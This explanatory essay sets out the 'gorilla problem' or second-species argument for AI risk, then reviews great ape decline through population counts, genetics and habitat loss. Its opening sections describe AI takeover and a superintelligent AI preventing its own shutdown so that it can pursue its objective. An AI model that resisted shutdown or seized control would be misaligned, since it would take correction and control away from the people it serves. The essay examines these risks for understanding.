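# The gorilla problem: what the fate of great apes under human dominance says about humans and superhuman AI

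## What the gorilla problem says, and which animals it is about

The gorilla problem is an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) based on a comparison with apes. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argued that humanity's fate would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did, if people ever built an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work.

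The name came five years later from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell defined the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, quotes the full definition alongside several other versions of the argument. Supremacy means roughly that human wishes prevail when they conflict with another party's. Autonomy is a group's ability to decide its own future, and a group can survive for a very long time without it. Russell also worries about survival. In a magazine article drawn from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that chimpanzees and other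 species survive "only because we deign to allow it", then turned to the species that humans have already wiped out.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the argument its general form and another name, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks.) Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually do these things better than humans, he argues, and if they do not want to obey, humanity may end up as the second most powerful "species" on Earth, unable to create a future worth having. Ngo treats Russell's gorilla problem as the same argument. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher quoted by AI Impacts, uses the argument when he has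 time for only two sentences on AI risk, but grants that its logic is far from airtight.

### The argument in four steps

With great apes as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans gained power over great apes because humans were more capable.
2. That power now decides what happens to great apes.
3. AI may gain a similar power over humans.
4. Human prospects would then rest on what AI does.

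The word "capable" in step 1 covers many different abilities. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, yet this hasn't improved their position. Ngo attributes human dominance to the set of skills behind large societies and technology. Some critics credit accumulated culture more than individual brains.

Step 2 does not require ill will. A company that clears forest for oil palm wants the land, and the orangutans who lived there starve or die as a by-product. This is incidental harm, which someone causes while pursuing something else, without wishing to hurt the victim. People also exercise power over apes when they treat them kindly. A government that draws a park boundary and pays rangers to patrol it is deciding the apes' future as surely as the oil palm company is.

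Most of the disagreement is over step 3, which the history of apes cannot establish. Ngo defends it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with what people want; and they would gain control of humanity's future. In the report's conclusion, Ngo is most confident of the claim about intelligence, followed by the claims about gaining control, conflicting goals and, last, AIs having large-scale goals. (Each ranking assumes that the earlier claims in the argument are true.) Ngo's doubt about large-scale goals bears on the ape comparison because it rests on the view that humans did not rise through intelligence alone. They also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and Ngo writes that expecting the same drive in a machine may be anthropomorphism.

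An obvious reply to step 3 is that people could switch the machine off. Bostrom answered it in 2015, in remarks that AI Impacts also quotes, by asking why chimpanzees had not switched off humanity, though they had reasons to. Humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at this than humans are. Russell adds that a machine would have grounds to prevent a shutdown even if it didn't fear death, because it would fail at almost any objective once somebody turned the power off.

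Step 4 leaves open whether things go well or badly, since an AI with total power over people might look after them. To show that dependence is dangerous, the argument also needs the premise that the AI would be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or people in general want. Ngo thinks this is the default, because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Russell reaches a similar conclusion because designers give a machine a fixed objective, and nobody knows how to write one that is complete and correct. An AI takeover would occur if misaligned AI gained effectively all power over human affairs.

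Forecasters estimate the odds of a new event from a set of past cases, called a reference class. For the second species argument in its general form, that class includes every nonhuman animal, from moths to elephants. Great apes are a small part of it, but they are the closest living relatives of humans and among the animals nearest to them in ability, and biologists have followed some of their populations for decades. If dominance by a more capable species has a typical result, great apes are a sensible place to look for it.

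### Control, numbers and extinction

People who discuss the gorilla problem often conflate three separate claims, about loss of control, population decline, and extinction. Loss of control means that humans decide where apes may live and whether anyone may shoot them.

Mountain gorillas show that a population can partly recover while having no say in how people manage it. Fewer than 620 were alive in the 1980s and more than 1,000 are alive now, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). (IUCN is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species.) As their numbers rose, people managed nearly everything around them. Park authorities guard the forest and vets treat the sick. Guides also get whole groups of gorillas used to the daily presence of people, a process primatologists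 call habituation, so that researchers and paying tourists can come close.

A population can also lose many of its members without losing control. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the survivors went on running Europe. Of the three losses, only extinction necessarily brings the other two.

Bostrom's sentence, Russell's definition and Ngo's conclusion are all mainly about control. AI Impacts goes further in its summary, in which humans lose control of the future and the future then loses most of its value. The loss of value depends on what the AI does once it is in charge, so that claim needs the premise about misalignment. Some of the confusion comes from the term "x-risk" in the page's title. It is short for existential risk, which covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Someone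 can therefore call an AI takeover an existential catastrophe and still expect eight billion people to live through it. A thriving gorilla population inside a guarded park is some evidence against the claim about extinction, but not against the claim about control.

### The great apes and how many are left

Biologists place humans in the great ape family, but conservationists normally use "great apes" to mean only the other seven species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the western and eastern gorillas, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans. Four of these species have subspecies, which are regional populations distinct enough to have their own names. Counting those subspecies and the three species that have none, there are 14 kinds of great ape. The African apes live mostly in forest, in a belt from Senegal to Tanzania. Orangutans live only on Borneo and Sumatra.

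Nearly all kinds of great ape are in decline. In 2018 the IUCN and the United Nations' Great Apes Survival Partnership reviewed all 14 and found that only one, the mountain gorilla, was increasing. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* reports that more than half were shrinking by over 4% a year, and the worst by up to 7%. A population halves in about 17 years if it loses 4% a year, and in less than ten if it loses 7%.

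The counts themselves vary a good deal in quality, and it helps to know how researchers arrive at them. Few people ever see a wild orangutan, but orangutans build nests to sleep in, so surveyors walk straight lines through the forest and count nests. Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (2026), walked 198 kilometres of such lines between 2021 and 2023 and converted nests to animals with a standard formula:

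orangutans per km² = nests per km² ÷ (share of animals that build nests × nests per animal per day × days a nest lasts)

The density estimate used a figure of 0.89 for the share of orangutans that build nests, a building rate of 1.8 nests a day, and a nest lifetime of 143 to 285 days, depending on altitude and forest type. A forest with 100 nests per square kilometre that each last 200 days would then hold about 0.31 orangutans per square kilometre, or about one for every three square kilometres.

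The result was 11,694 Sumatran orangutans and 716 Tapanuli orangutans. The Tapanuli figure is less certain. An earlier study in Batang Toru, the Tapanuli orangutan's only home, had found that nests there last about 500 days, but Hadi and colleagues used shorter values to keep their results comparable with a 2011 baseline. Using 500 days would cut the estimate by more than half. The 19.5% decline in Sumatran orangutans, about 1.8% a year, is more reliable because the same conversion applies at both dates.

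Older estimates put the Tapanuli orangutan population in the high 700s, but the newer, lower estimate may reflect better surveying rather than a decline, as Inside Climate News' *The World's Rarest Great Ape Is Worse Off Than We Thought* (2026) explains. After the survey, in November 2025, extreme rain set off tens of thousands of landslides in Batang Toru. *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape* (Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 58 orangutans died, with a range of 18 to 120, assuming that every animal in a landslide's path was killed. Subtracting those deaths from the survey's estimate leaves about 650.

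Published totals for the Bornean orangutan disagree. Down To Earth gave about 57,350 in 2026. The conservationist Erik Meijaard put the range of current estimates at 75,000 to 100,000, as the Taipei Times (2018) reported, while the IUCN's figure for 2016 was about 105,000. Meijaard attributed the spread to uncertainty about how many orangutans live in plantations and burned forest. The differences between these totals therefore don't measure a decline, although other evidence leaves little doubt that there has been one.

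African apes that live in small areas are easier to count. Censuses in 2015 and 2018 put the number of mountain gorillas at 1,063. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says early results from a new census show a further rise. According to Senckenberg, fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain, after a fall of roughly 60% in about 20 years. The Cross River gorilla has fewer than 250 mature individuals (animals able to breed), according to Re:wild's *The world's 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025*. State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives only a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000 for the bonobo, because researchers have surveyed just 30% of its historic range.

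Western lowland gorillas and chimpanzees range over much more ground, a lot of it remote or dangerous to work in. Gorilla Journal's *The APES Atlas* (2026) describes coverage of the western lowland gorilla as thin for its range. The *Abundance Annex* to the *State of the Apes* series lists surveys site by site, in bands such as 1,001 to 5,000 animals. Each of the five floors in the table is the sum of the lowest numbers in these bands. The floors leave out every unsurveyed forest and every survey in which gorilla nests could not be distinguished from chimpanzee nests, so the true totals must be higher, perhaps many times higher for the eastern chimpanzee. Some of the surveys are more than ten years old.

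| Great ape | Where it lives | Number in the wild | Red List category | Trend | Source for number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | Cameroon to Angola | Floor of 100,000 | Critically Endangered | Falling | *Abundance Annex* |
| Cross River gorilla | Nigeria–Cameroon border | Under 250 mature animals | Critically Endangered | Falling | Re:wild |
| Grauer's gorilla | Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Under 7,000 | Critically Endangered | Falling | Senckenberg |
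| Mountain gorilla | Uganda, Rwanda, DRC | 1,063 (2015 and 2018) | Endangered | Rising | Xinhua |
| Western chimpanzee | Senegal to Ghana | Floor of 20,000 | Critically Endangered | Falling | *Abundance Annex* |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | Nigeria, Cameroon | Floor of 2,000 | Endangered | Falling | *Abundance Annex* |
| Central chimpanzee | Cameroon to Angola | Floor of 25,000 | Endangered | Falling | *Abundance Annex* |
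| Eastern chimpanzee | Central African Republic to Tanzania | Floor of 15,000 | Endangered | Falling | *Abundance Annex* |
| Bonobo | DRC | At least 15,000–20,000 | Endangered | Falling | State of the Apes |
| Bornean orangutan (three subspecies) | Borneo | About 57,350, disputed | Critically Endangered | Falling | Down To Earth |
| Sumatran orangutan | Northern Sumatra | 11,694 (2021–2023) | Critically Endangered | Falling | Hadi and colleagues |
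| Tapanuli orangutan | Batang Toru, Sumatra | About 650 (after November 2025) | Critically Endangered | Falling | Inside Climate News |

Every great ape species is threatened, but none has gone extinct in the period of modern records. Meijaard and colleagues write that it is still possible to prevent the Tapanuli orangutan from becoming the first great ape species to go extinct in modern times. Some countries, however, have probably lost all of their great apes. The *Abundance Annex* marks the western chimpanzee as possibly extinct in Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo, and lists many forests in Ivory Coast where it has disappeared.

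### What the Red List categories mean

The IUCN's Red List classifies species by their risk of extinction. From safest to worst, its categories are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild (alive only in captivity or outside the natural range) and Extinct. Species that nobody has assessed, or for which the data are too poor, have separate labels. The term "threatened" applies only to species listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered.

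Assessors check a species against five criteria, and it needs to meet only one to qualify. The most important for great apes is the speed of decline. A species is normally Critically Endangered if it has lost at least 80% of its numbers over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and Endangered if it has lost at least 50%. The thresholds are higher where the causes have clearly stopped and the damage is reversible. A great ape generation lasts 20 years or more, so three generations cover most of a human lifetime, and assessors may include projected future losses. Under another criterion, a species with a small and still shrinking population can be Critically Endangered below 250 mature individuals and Endangered below 2,500. The remaining criteria cover small ranges, very small populations whatever their trend, and the calculated probability of extinction.

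So the category is a poor guide to how many animals there are. By the figures above, there are at least 90 times as many western lowland gorillas as mountain gorillas, but the western lowland gorilla is in a worse category because its numbers are falling and the mountain gorilla's are not.

A species can be at low risk of extinction even after losing most of what it once had. The IUCN therefore uses a second measure, the Green Status, which scores how close a species is to full recovery, defined as having viable populations across its natural range that play their normal part in the ecosystem. Senckenberg reports that mountain gorillas score 25% and Grauer's gorillas 15%. The assessors measured recovery against the range that eastern gorillas occupied around the turn of the nineteenth century. Assessors also estimate what would have happened without conservation to work out how much it has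 contributed.

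## When great apes declined, compared with when humans became capable

Humans were more capable than great apes long before most ape populations began to fall steeply. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and come from people whose brains were about as large as ours. For nearly all the time since, humans were few and produced little. Perhaps five million people were alive when farming began, about 12,000 years ago. The population reached a billion around 1800, 2.5 billion in 1950 and more than eight billion today. World economic output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, with most of that growth after 1950.

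Great apes should have started declining early if human ability alone determines what happens to them, and late if human population and wealth matter more.

### How geneticists estimate past ape numbers

Nobody counted wild apes before the twentieth century, and bones rarely last in tropical forest soil, so most of the long record comes from DNA. An ape inherits one copy of each chromosome from its mother and one from its father. The share of positions at which the two copies differ is called heterozygosity. In a small population, both copies of a stretch of DNA usually descend from an ancestor who lived quite recently, so they have had little time to build up differences. For a population of steady size:

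heterozygosity ≈ 4 × effective population size × mutations per position per generation

The effective population size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity as the real one, and is usually well below the number of living animals. *Mountain gorilla genomes reveal the impact of long-term population decline and inbreeding* (Xue, Prado-Martinez and colleagues, 2015) reports a heterozygosity of about 0.00065 in eastern gorillas and 0.0019 in western lowland gorillas. Dividing these figures by four times the paper's mutation rate, 1.25 per hundred million positions per generation, gives effective sizes of about 13,000 and 38,000.

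Those are averages over a very long time. Geneticists can reconstruct the rises and falls because each stretch of a genome has its own history. The two copies of one stretch may share an ancestor from 50,000 years ago, while the two copies of the next may share one from 400,000 years ago. If unusually many stretches trace back to the same period, the population was probably small then. A single animal's genome has enough stretches to estimate a curve of effective size over time. The curve is unreliable for roughly the last ten thousand years, because few stretches have such recent ancestors. Its dates also depend on the assumed mutation rate, and halving the rate doubles every date.

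Signs of inbreeding help show what happened to a population in the recent past. An animal whose parents are related can inherit the same long piece of chromosome from both. Chromosomes swap segments in every generation, which breaks long shared pieces into short ones, so the very long pieces must come from relatives who mated recently.

Prado-Martinez, Sudmant and Kidd (2013), in *Great ape genetic diversity and population history*, applied these methods to 79 great apes and nine humans and found that ape populations had risen and fallen many times without the involvement of modern humans. The population of the common ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos collapsed some time after three million years ago. Chimpanzee numbers then grew from about a million years ago. Eastern chimpanzees increased about 500,000 years ago, central chimpanzees peaked 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, and western chimpanzees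 peaked about 150,000 years ago before a sudden fall.

The 79 apes had more than twice as many variable DNA positions as geneticists had found in over a thousand people. Prado-Martinez and colleagues estimated the long-term effective population size of African humans at 14,000 to 28,000, compared with 24,000 to 49,000 for central chimpanzees and 27,000 to 54,000 for western lowland gorillas. Effective sizes aren't head counts, but these estimates are not evidence that greater ability had made humans numerous for most of their history.

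### Gorillas were declining long before anyone farmed

Xue and colleagues sequenced seven mountain gorillas and six Grauer's gorillas, the two kinds of eastern gorilla, and found that both populations had been shrinking for about 100,000 years. This long decline complicates any simple account in which apes declined when humans arrived. The most recent effective population sizes they estimated are 273 for mountain gorillas and 290 for Grauer's gorillas. In both kinds, an individual's two sets of chromosomes are identical along more than a third of their length, compared with 14% in western lowland gorillas. The many very long identical stretches in mountain gorillas indicate that their parents are, on average, about as closely related as half-siblings.

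After long inbreeding, mountain gorillas carry more mildly harmful mutations than western gorillas, because natural selection removes such mutations less effectively in small populations. But they carry fewer mutations that disable a gene outright, because inbred animals are more likely to inherit two copies, and those that do tend to die or fail to breed. Xue and colleagues compare the long decline to that of Neanderthals before they disappeared, but point out that eastern gorillas have lasted thousands of generations at low numbers.

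A decline that began 100,000 years ago is hard to blame on people, and changes in forest cover are a plausible alternative cause. Between 26,000 and 19,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, dry savannah replaced tropical forest over much of the Congo basin. Western gorilla numbers fell at about that time, and eastern and western gorillas stopped interbreeding. Xue and colleagues suggest that the loss of forest caused both changes. Gorilla numbers rose when forest spread again. *Significant loss of mitochondrial diversity within the last century* (2018), which compared more than 100 eastern gorilla mitochondrial genomes, estimates that Grauer's gorillas increased between 7,500 and 2,500 years ago. By then, people with fully modern brains had lived in Africa for hundreds of thousands of years.

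To separate recent harm from this older history, *Historical Genomes Reveal the Genomic Consequences of Recent Population Decline* (van der Valk, Díez-del-Molino and colleagues, 2019) compares the genomes of modern gorillas with those of museum specimens collected between 1910 and 1962, seven from Grauer's gorillas and four from mountain gorillas. In four or five generations, Grauer's gorillas had lost about 20% of their heterozygosity, the share of positions at which an animal's two chromosome copies differ. The share of the genome in very long stretches where the two copies are identical had risen by 24%, and mutations that damage genes had become more common. Mountain gorillas had lost about 3% of their heterozygosity, too little to distinguish from chance in so small a sample.

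Van der Valk and colleagues attribute the contrast to the populations' histories. Grauer's gorillas had expanded earlier and had diversity to lose when their numbers crashed, whereas mountain gorillas had been few for some 10,000 years, and their low point in the 1980s was brief. (The paper puts the Grauer's crash at 80% in 20 years, steeper than the 60% that Senckenberg now gives.) The low genetic diversity of mountain gorillas therefore mostly dates from long ago, although they came close to extinction in the twentieth century. Cross River gorillas are closer to the Grauer's pattern. *Past Connectivity but Recent Inbreeding in Cross River Gorillas* used DNA from single hairs to show that a once-connected population has recently become inbred.

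### Climate or people?

A changing climate drove an ape species extinct without human help. *Gigantopithecus blacki*, a relative of the orangutan that may have stood three metres tall, lived in the forests of southern China. Yingqi Zhang, Kira Westaway and colleagues (2024), in *The demise of the giant ape Gigantopithecus blacki*, dated material from 22 caves and placed its extinction between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. The forests had become more open and more seasonal. *Gigantopithecus* ate poor, fibrous food when fruit was scarce, while the orangutans that lived alongside it adjusted their diet and survived. *Homo sapiens* had only recently appeared and, as far as anyone knows, had not reached China.

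Orangutans declined later, and people probably did contribute. Orangutans once lived from southern China to Java. Fossil sites show that by 12,000 years ago they survived only on Borneo and Sumatra, about 20% of their former range (Spehar, Sheil and colleagues, 2018, *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene*). The usual explanation was the last ice age, which replaced much of the region's closed forest with savannah. Rising seas then stopped orangutans from recolonising places such as the Malay Peninsula. Fossils at some sites do show orangutans vanishing after open vegetation arrived.

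But orangutans had lived through earlier ice ages with similar effects on the forest. They had used fairly open woodland as well as closed forest, and they eat a wider variety of foods than gibbons, which kept more of their range. The new factor by the last ice age was modern humans, who reached mainland Southeast Asia at least 70,000 years ago. Hunters at Niah Cave in northern Borneo may have been killing orangutans 45,000 years ago.

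Spehar and colleagues try to match orangutan declines to changes in human abilities. Light spears and possibly arrows, which made it practical to hunt animals in trees, became widespread around 12,000 years ago. At Niah, tree-living primates rose from about 15% of the animal remains to between 23% and 49%. The blowgun probably reached Borneo within the last 4,000 years. Iron tools, which people needed to clear forest on a large scale, spread slowly inland from about 1,000 years ago. Genetic estimates place the decline of Bornean orangutans between 2,000 and 200 years ago, which fits this sequence well.

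Sumatra fits less well, because genetic estimates date the drop in orangutan numbers there to about 24,000 years ago, when the climate was at its harshest and some 12,000 years before the better weapons were common. Spehar and colleagues conclude that orangutans would have recovered from the cold, as they had before, if people had not also been hunting them and burning forest. This combined explanation seems the most reasonable, though the dates have wide margins of error and climate alone may have caused part of the loss.

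Geneticists have also tried to date the orangutan decline in one part of Borneo directly. Goossens, Chikhi and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans*, collected hair and dung from 200 orangutans along the Kinabatangan River in the Malaysian state of Sabah. They concluded that the population had fallen by more than 95%, with a median estimate that the decline began about 210 years ago. Before the genetic data were included, their model assigned a 62% probability to the decline having begun more than 10,000 years ago. The data reduced this to 1.4%.

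The evidence against an ice-age cause is therefore strong, but the evidence for modern logging is weaker than it looks. Goossens and colleagues counted time in generations and assumed that an orangutan generation lasts eight years, whereas Prado-Martinez and colleagues used 26 years. With the longer figure, the median estimate moves back to nearly 700 years ago, well before commercial logging began in Sabah in 1890. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* (Sharma, Arora and colleagues, 2012), attributes the decline on Borneo to a combination of climate change, the first modern humans, farmers and recent habitat loss.

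### The steep decline

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 orangutans during a stay in Borneo in 1855. To test whether orangutans were easier to find then, Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, gathered records of 77 expeditions from hunters' accounts, museum catalogues and a questionnaire to researchers. They limited the comparison to forest with little disturbance. By their estimate, a traveller met an orangutan every second day in 1850 and every thirteenth day in 2005, roughly a sixfold drop.

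That number is uncertain. Victorian collectors seldom reported trips on which they found nothing, so the estimate uses only expeditions that met at least one orangutan. Modern surveyors often look for nests and may walk past the animals. When the researchers included only modern surveys meant to spot orangutans directly, the drop was about threefold. Orangutans may also have become warier of people, and their density may not have fallen by the same factor as encounters. A large decline is still the best explanation. It seems to have begun more than a century before large-scale deforestation, and Meijaard and colleagues think hunting fits the pattern best.

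In the twentieth century, people began clearing the apes' forests as well as hunting them. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* estimates that orangutan density across the island fell from about 15 per 100 square kilometres in 1997–2002 to 10 in 2009–2015.

The western chimpanzee's decline is one of the best measured in Africa. In *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (2017), Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues compared repeated nest counts at 20 sites and estimated that the subspecies lost about 80% of its numbers between 1990 and 2014, or around 6% a year. A status report in *Grands singes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a document from CITES, the convention that regulates wildlife trade, cites the study for an 80% loss in Ivory Coast alone, but the figure in the study's title is for the whole subspecies.

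Other African apes have declined at different speeds. The CITES report estimates that there were about 362,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013, 19% fewer than eight years earlier. Surveys of central chimpanzees between 2003 and 2013 found no statistically significant decline. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the number of eastern chimpanzees fell by 22% to 45% over about two decades, and by 80% or more at some important sites.

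Great apes have declined far faster in modern times than in ancient times. Orangutans lost about four fifths of their range over thousands of years, possibly tens of thousands, while western chimpanzees lost about the same share of their population in 24 years. Range and population are different measures, but no plausible conversion between them would explain a several-hundredfold difference in pace.

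| Period | Humans | Great apes |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–100,000 years ago | Earliest known *Homo sapiens*; small foraging groups | Central and western chimpanzees peak; *Gigantopithecus* dies out |
| 100,000–26,000 years ago | Modern humans spread through Asia | Eastern gorillas decline slowly; orangutans still live on the Asian mainland |
| 26,000–12,000 years ago | Better hunting weapons near the end of the period | Western gorillas fall as forest shrinks; orangutans are left with about 20% of their range |
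| 12,000 years ago to 1800 | Farming, iron and long-distance trade; about 5 million people become 1 billion | Grauer's gorillas increase for a time; Bornean orangutans decline late in the period |
| 1800–1950 | Guns and colonial trade; 2.5 billion people by 1950 | Orangutan encounters fall even in little-disturbed forest |
| Since 1950 | Over 8 billion people; output up more than tenfold | Most kinds fall steeply; mountain gorillas fall, then partly recover |

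### Why the harm came so late

The oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils are about 300,000 years old. If human superiority began then, the 175 or so years of great ape decline since 1850 make up about 0.06% of it, and the years since 1950 about 0.025%. The starting date is a matter of judgement. Counting from 70,000 years ago, when modern humans were in Southeast Asia, raises these shares to about 0.25% and 0.1%. They rise much more if the early losses of orangutans count as human harm. If that harm began 24,000 years ago, it covers 8% of the longer span and about a third of the shorter one.

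These percentages also leave out species that went extinct. Spehar and colleagues mention the moas of New Zealand and the giant lemurs of Madagascar, which disappeared within a thousand years of first human contact. Neanderthals, much closer relatives of modern humans than any ape, vanished about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, although researchers dispute the cause. Today's great apes are the human relatives that survived, so the delay before their decline was probably longer than typical.

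The delay was partly due to distance. Few people lived in Borneo's swamp forests, which probably held most of the island's orangutans, until commercial extraction began in the nineteenth century. There are two main explanations for why people eventually came.

One explanation is that harm to great apes follows the scale of the human economy more than human ability. This fits the timing of the declines since 1850, their acceleration after 1950, and some local histories. People in the Kelabit Highlands of Borneo were growing sago 3,000 years ago, but they began clearing forest on a large scale only about 450 years ago, when metal tools arrived and long-distance trade grew. They were presumably no more intelligent than their ancestors. In eastern Sabah, trade with China in forest products and animal parts flourished from the fifteenth century, and *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama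 Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* suggests that hunting may have wiped out orangutans locally in the centuries since.

Economic scale explains the earlier declines poorly. Orangutans lost most of their range when the world's human population was smaller than that of a large modern city. On Borneo, they are missing from some apparently suitable forests where small bands of nomads once hunted, but they survived better near settled farmers, who had less time to hunt. People with a tiny economy can evidently do great damage to a slow-breeding animal. Growth does not guarantee decline either, because mountain gorilla numbers have risen since the 1980s in one of the most densely populated parts of rural Africa.

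The other explanation is that humans already had the ability but needed a very long time to build up the knowledge to use it. Each generation had to learn what the last one knew before adding anything, and small, scattered groups lost some of their inventions. This at least roughly accounts for the steps in the orangutan record, where new weapons, iron and then guns were each followed by heavier losses. It explains more of the record than economic scale does, because it covers the older losses as well as the modern ones. The two explanations are connected, because a large economy is a product of accumulated knowledge.

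People with similar tools treated apes very differently, so what people wanted mattered as well as what they were able to do. Meijaard and colleagues report that orangutans are absent from most of western Sabah, where people hunted them heavily for meat and medicine, but common in the east, where the forests were uninhabited or the local people had no tradition of hunting primates.

The reason great apes declined so long after humans became capable affects how soon AI might do harm. If harm depends mainly on economic scale, an AI that outthinks people but controls few machines might do little damage for a long time, and people could monitor how much of the economy it runs. If the delay came from slow learning, AI may skip most of that delay. Developers train AI on writing that took humanity thousands of years to produce, and they can run as many copies of a finished system as their computers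 allow. Ngo similarly argues that AIs could overtake humans through copying and by learning from one another. An AI would also start with mines, power stations and factories already built, though it would still need people or robots to do physical work.

So the 300,000 years that apes had are a bad guide to how long humans would have. A better guide is the time between people gaining a new way to reach apes and apes becoming scarce. On Borneo, guns became common from the eighteenth century, and orangutans were much harder to find by the end of the twentieth century. West Africa lost most of its western chimpanzees in 24 years, less than half a chimpanzee's maximum lifespan.

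## How clearing, logging and mining remove ape habitat

Unlike hunters, most people who take apes' forest want something other than the apes, such as land for oil palm, the ore under the trees or a field to farm. Their decisions can wipe out a population of apes even if none of them has ever seen an ape.

### From a licence to a fragment

On Borneo, habitat loss often starts with a concession, a government licence that lets a company use an area of forest for a set purpose. A logging concession allows the company to cut only selected large trees, while an oil palm or industrial timber concession allows it to fell all the trees and plant a single crop. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species*, a 2012 mapping study, compared these concessions with the range of the Bornean orangutan. Only 22% of the range was in protected areas. Logging concessions covered another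 29%, oil palm concessions 19% and industrial timber concessions 6%. The remaining 24% was outside both protected areas and concessions.

If people cleared everything except protected areas and logging concessions, orangutans would lose 49% of their range. Even that forecast is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody clears protected forest and that every logging concession stays in use. It also leaves out mining and hunting.

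Companies usually have to build a road into a forest before they can do anything else there. Huang He, China's consul general in Medan, Sumatra, defended a dam project in orangutan forest on these grounds: "Building a hydroelectric power plant requires first constructing the road." The remark appears in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia China rejects illegality claims over Batang Toru project developer seeks reaudit*.

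Selective logging opens gaps in the canopy, which dries out the air beneath. More trees die, ground fires start more easily, and the large trees that give primates food and shelter grow back poorly, according to *Primates in peril*, a review of four countries including Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Apes can often stay in such a forest, at least for a time, but they are much less likely to stay where a company replaces the whole forest with a crop. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* attributes most of the island's forest loss to clearing inside plantation concessions, and much less to clearing inside logging concessions.

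Clearing also breaks up the remaining forest. Suppose that people disturb a forest up to one kilometre in from its edge. A square block of 10 by 10 kilometres then has 64 square kilometres of undisturbed interior. If the same area of forest is split into 25 separate blocks of 2 by 2 kilometres, it has no undisturbed interior. Each block would also be too small for a single orangutan, since Meijaard and colleagues give the home range of a female as 5 to 8.5 square kilometres and that of a male as about 25. Apes in small fragments have few potential mates, and one fire can kill a whole group.

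Fire also harms apes in uncut forest. Hanung (2026) reported in *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* that smoke from burning forest and peatland was choking orangutans in Indonesian Borneo in October 2026. Settlers and hunters also use the company's roads, so killings of orangutans become more common near newly cleared land.

### Most of Borneo's lost orangutans lived in standing forest

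Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, including nearly 99,000 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat, according to *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*. In *Global Demand for Natural Resources Eliminated More Than 100,000 Bornean Orangutans* (2018), Maria Voigt and colleagues tested whether the orangutans had disappeared along with the trees.

They collected counts of about 36,500 orangutan nests from surveys across the island between 1999 and 2015. They used these to build a statistical model of how orangutan density depends on conditions such as climate, forest cover and human pressure, then used the model to estimate density in each part of the range at different dates. Finally, they compared the estimates with satellite maps showing which places people had logged, cleared or planted, and which were still primary forest.

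An estimated 148,500 orangutans disappeared in 16 years. During that time, logging, clearing or plantations affected areas where roughly half of the population had been living. Orangutan density fell fastest on cleared land, but this accounted for only a small part of the total loss. Far more orangutans disappeared from selectively logged and primary forest.

More orangutans could disappear from standing forest than from cleared forest, even at a lower rate of loss, because many more lived there to begin with. To take invented numbers, if 10,000 animals live in forest that is then cleared and 75% of them disappear, the loss is 7,500. If 200,000 live in forest that stays and 40% of them disappear, the loss is 80,000. Something other than clearing must have removed the animals in standing forest, and Voigt and colleagues consider hunting a major cause.

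The estimate of 148,500 lost orangutans is less certain than the pattern. It is the difference between two modelled populations, so it includes young that were never born as well as animals that died. If 75,000 to 100,000 orangutans remained in 2018, as Meijaard thought, the estimate implies that Borneo lost 60% to 66% of its orangutans in 16 years. But the trend analysis for Borneo found that density fell by only about a third over a similar period. Both studies rely on nest counts, so their totals depend on how long a nest is assumed to last. A loss of over 100,000 is still plausible.

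Voigt and colleagues also projected that Borneo would lose another 45,300 orangutans to land clearing alone over the following 35 years. So clearing is still a serious threat, although it explains a minority of past losses. Its effects are also harder to reverse than those of hunting, because an ape population can in principle recover when people stop shooting, but only if the forest is still there.

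### Habitat and mines in Africa

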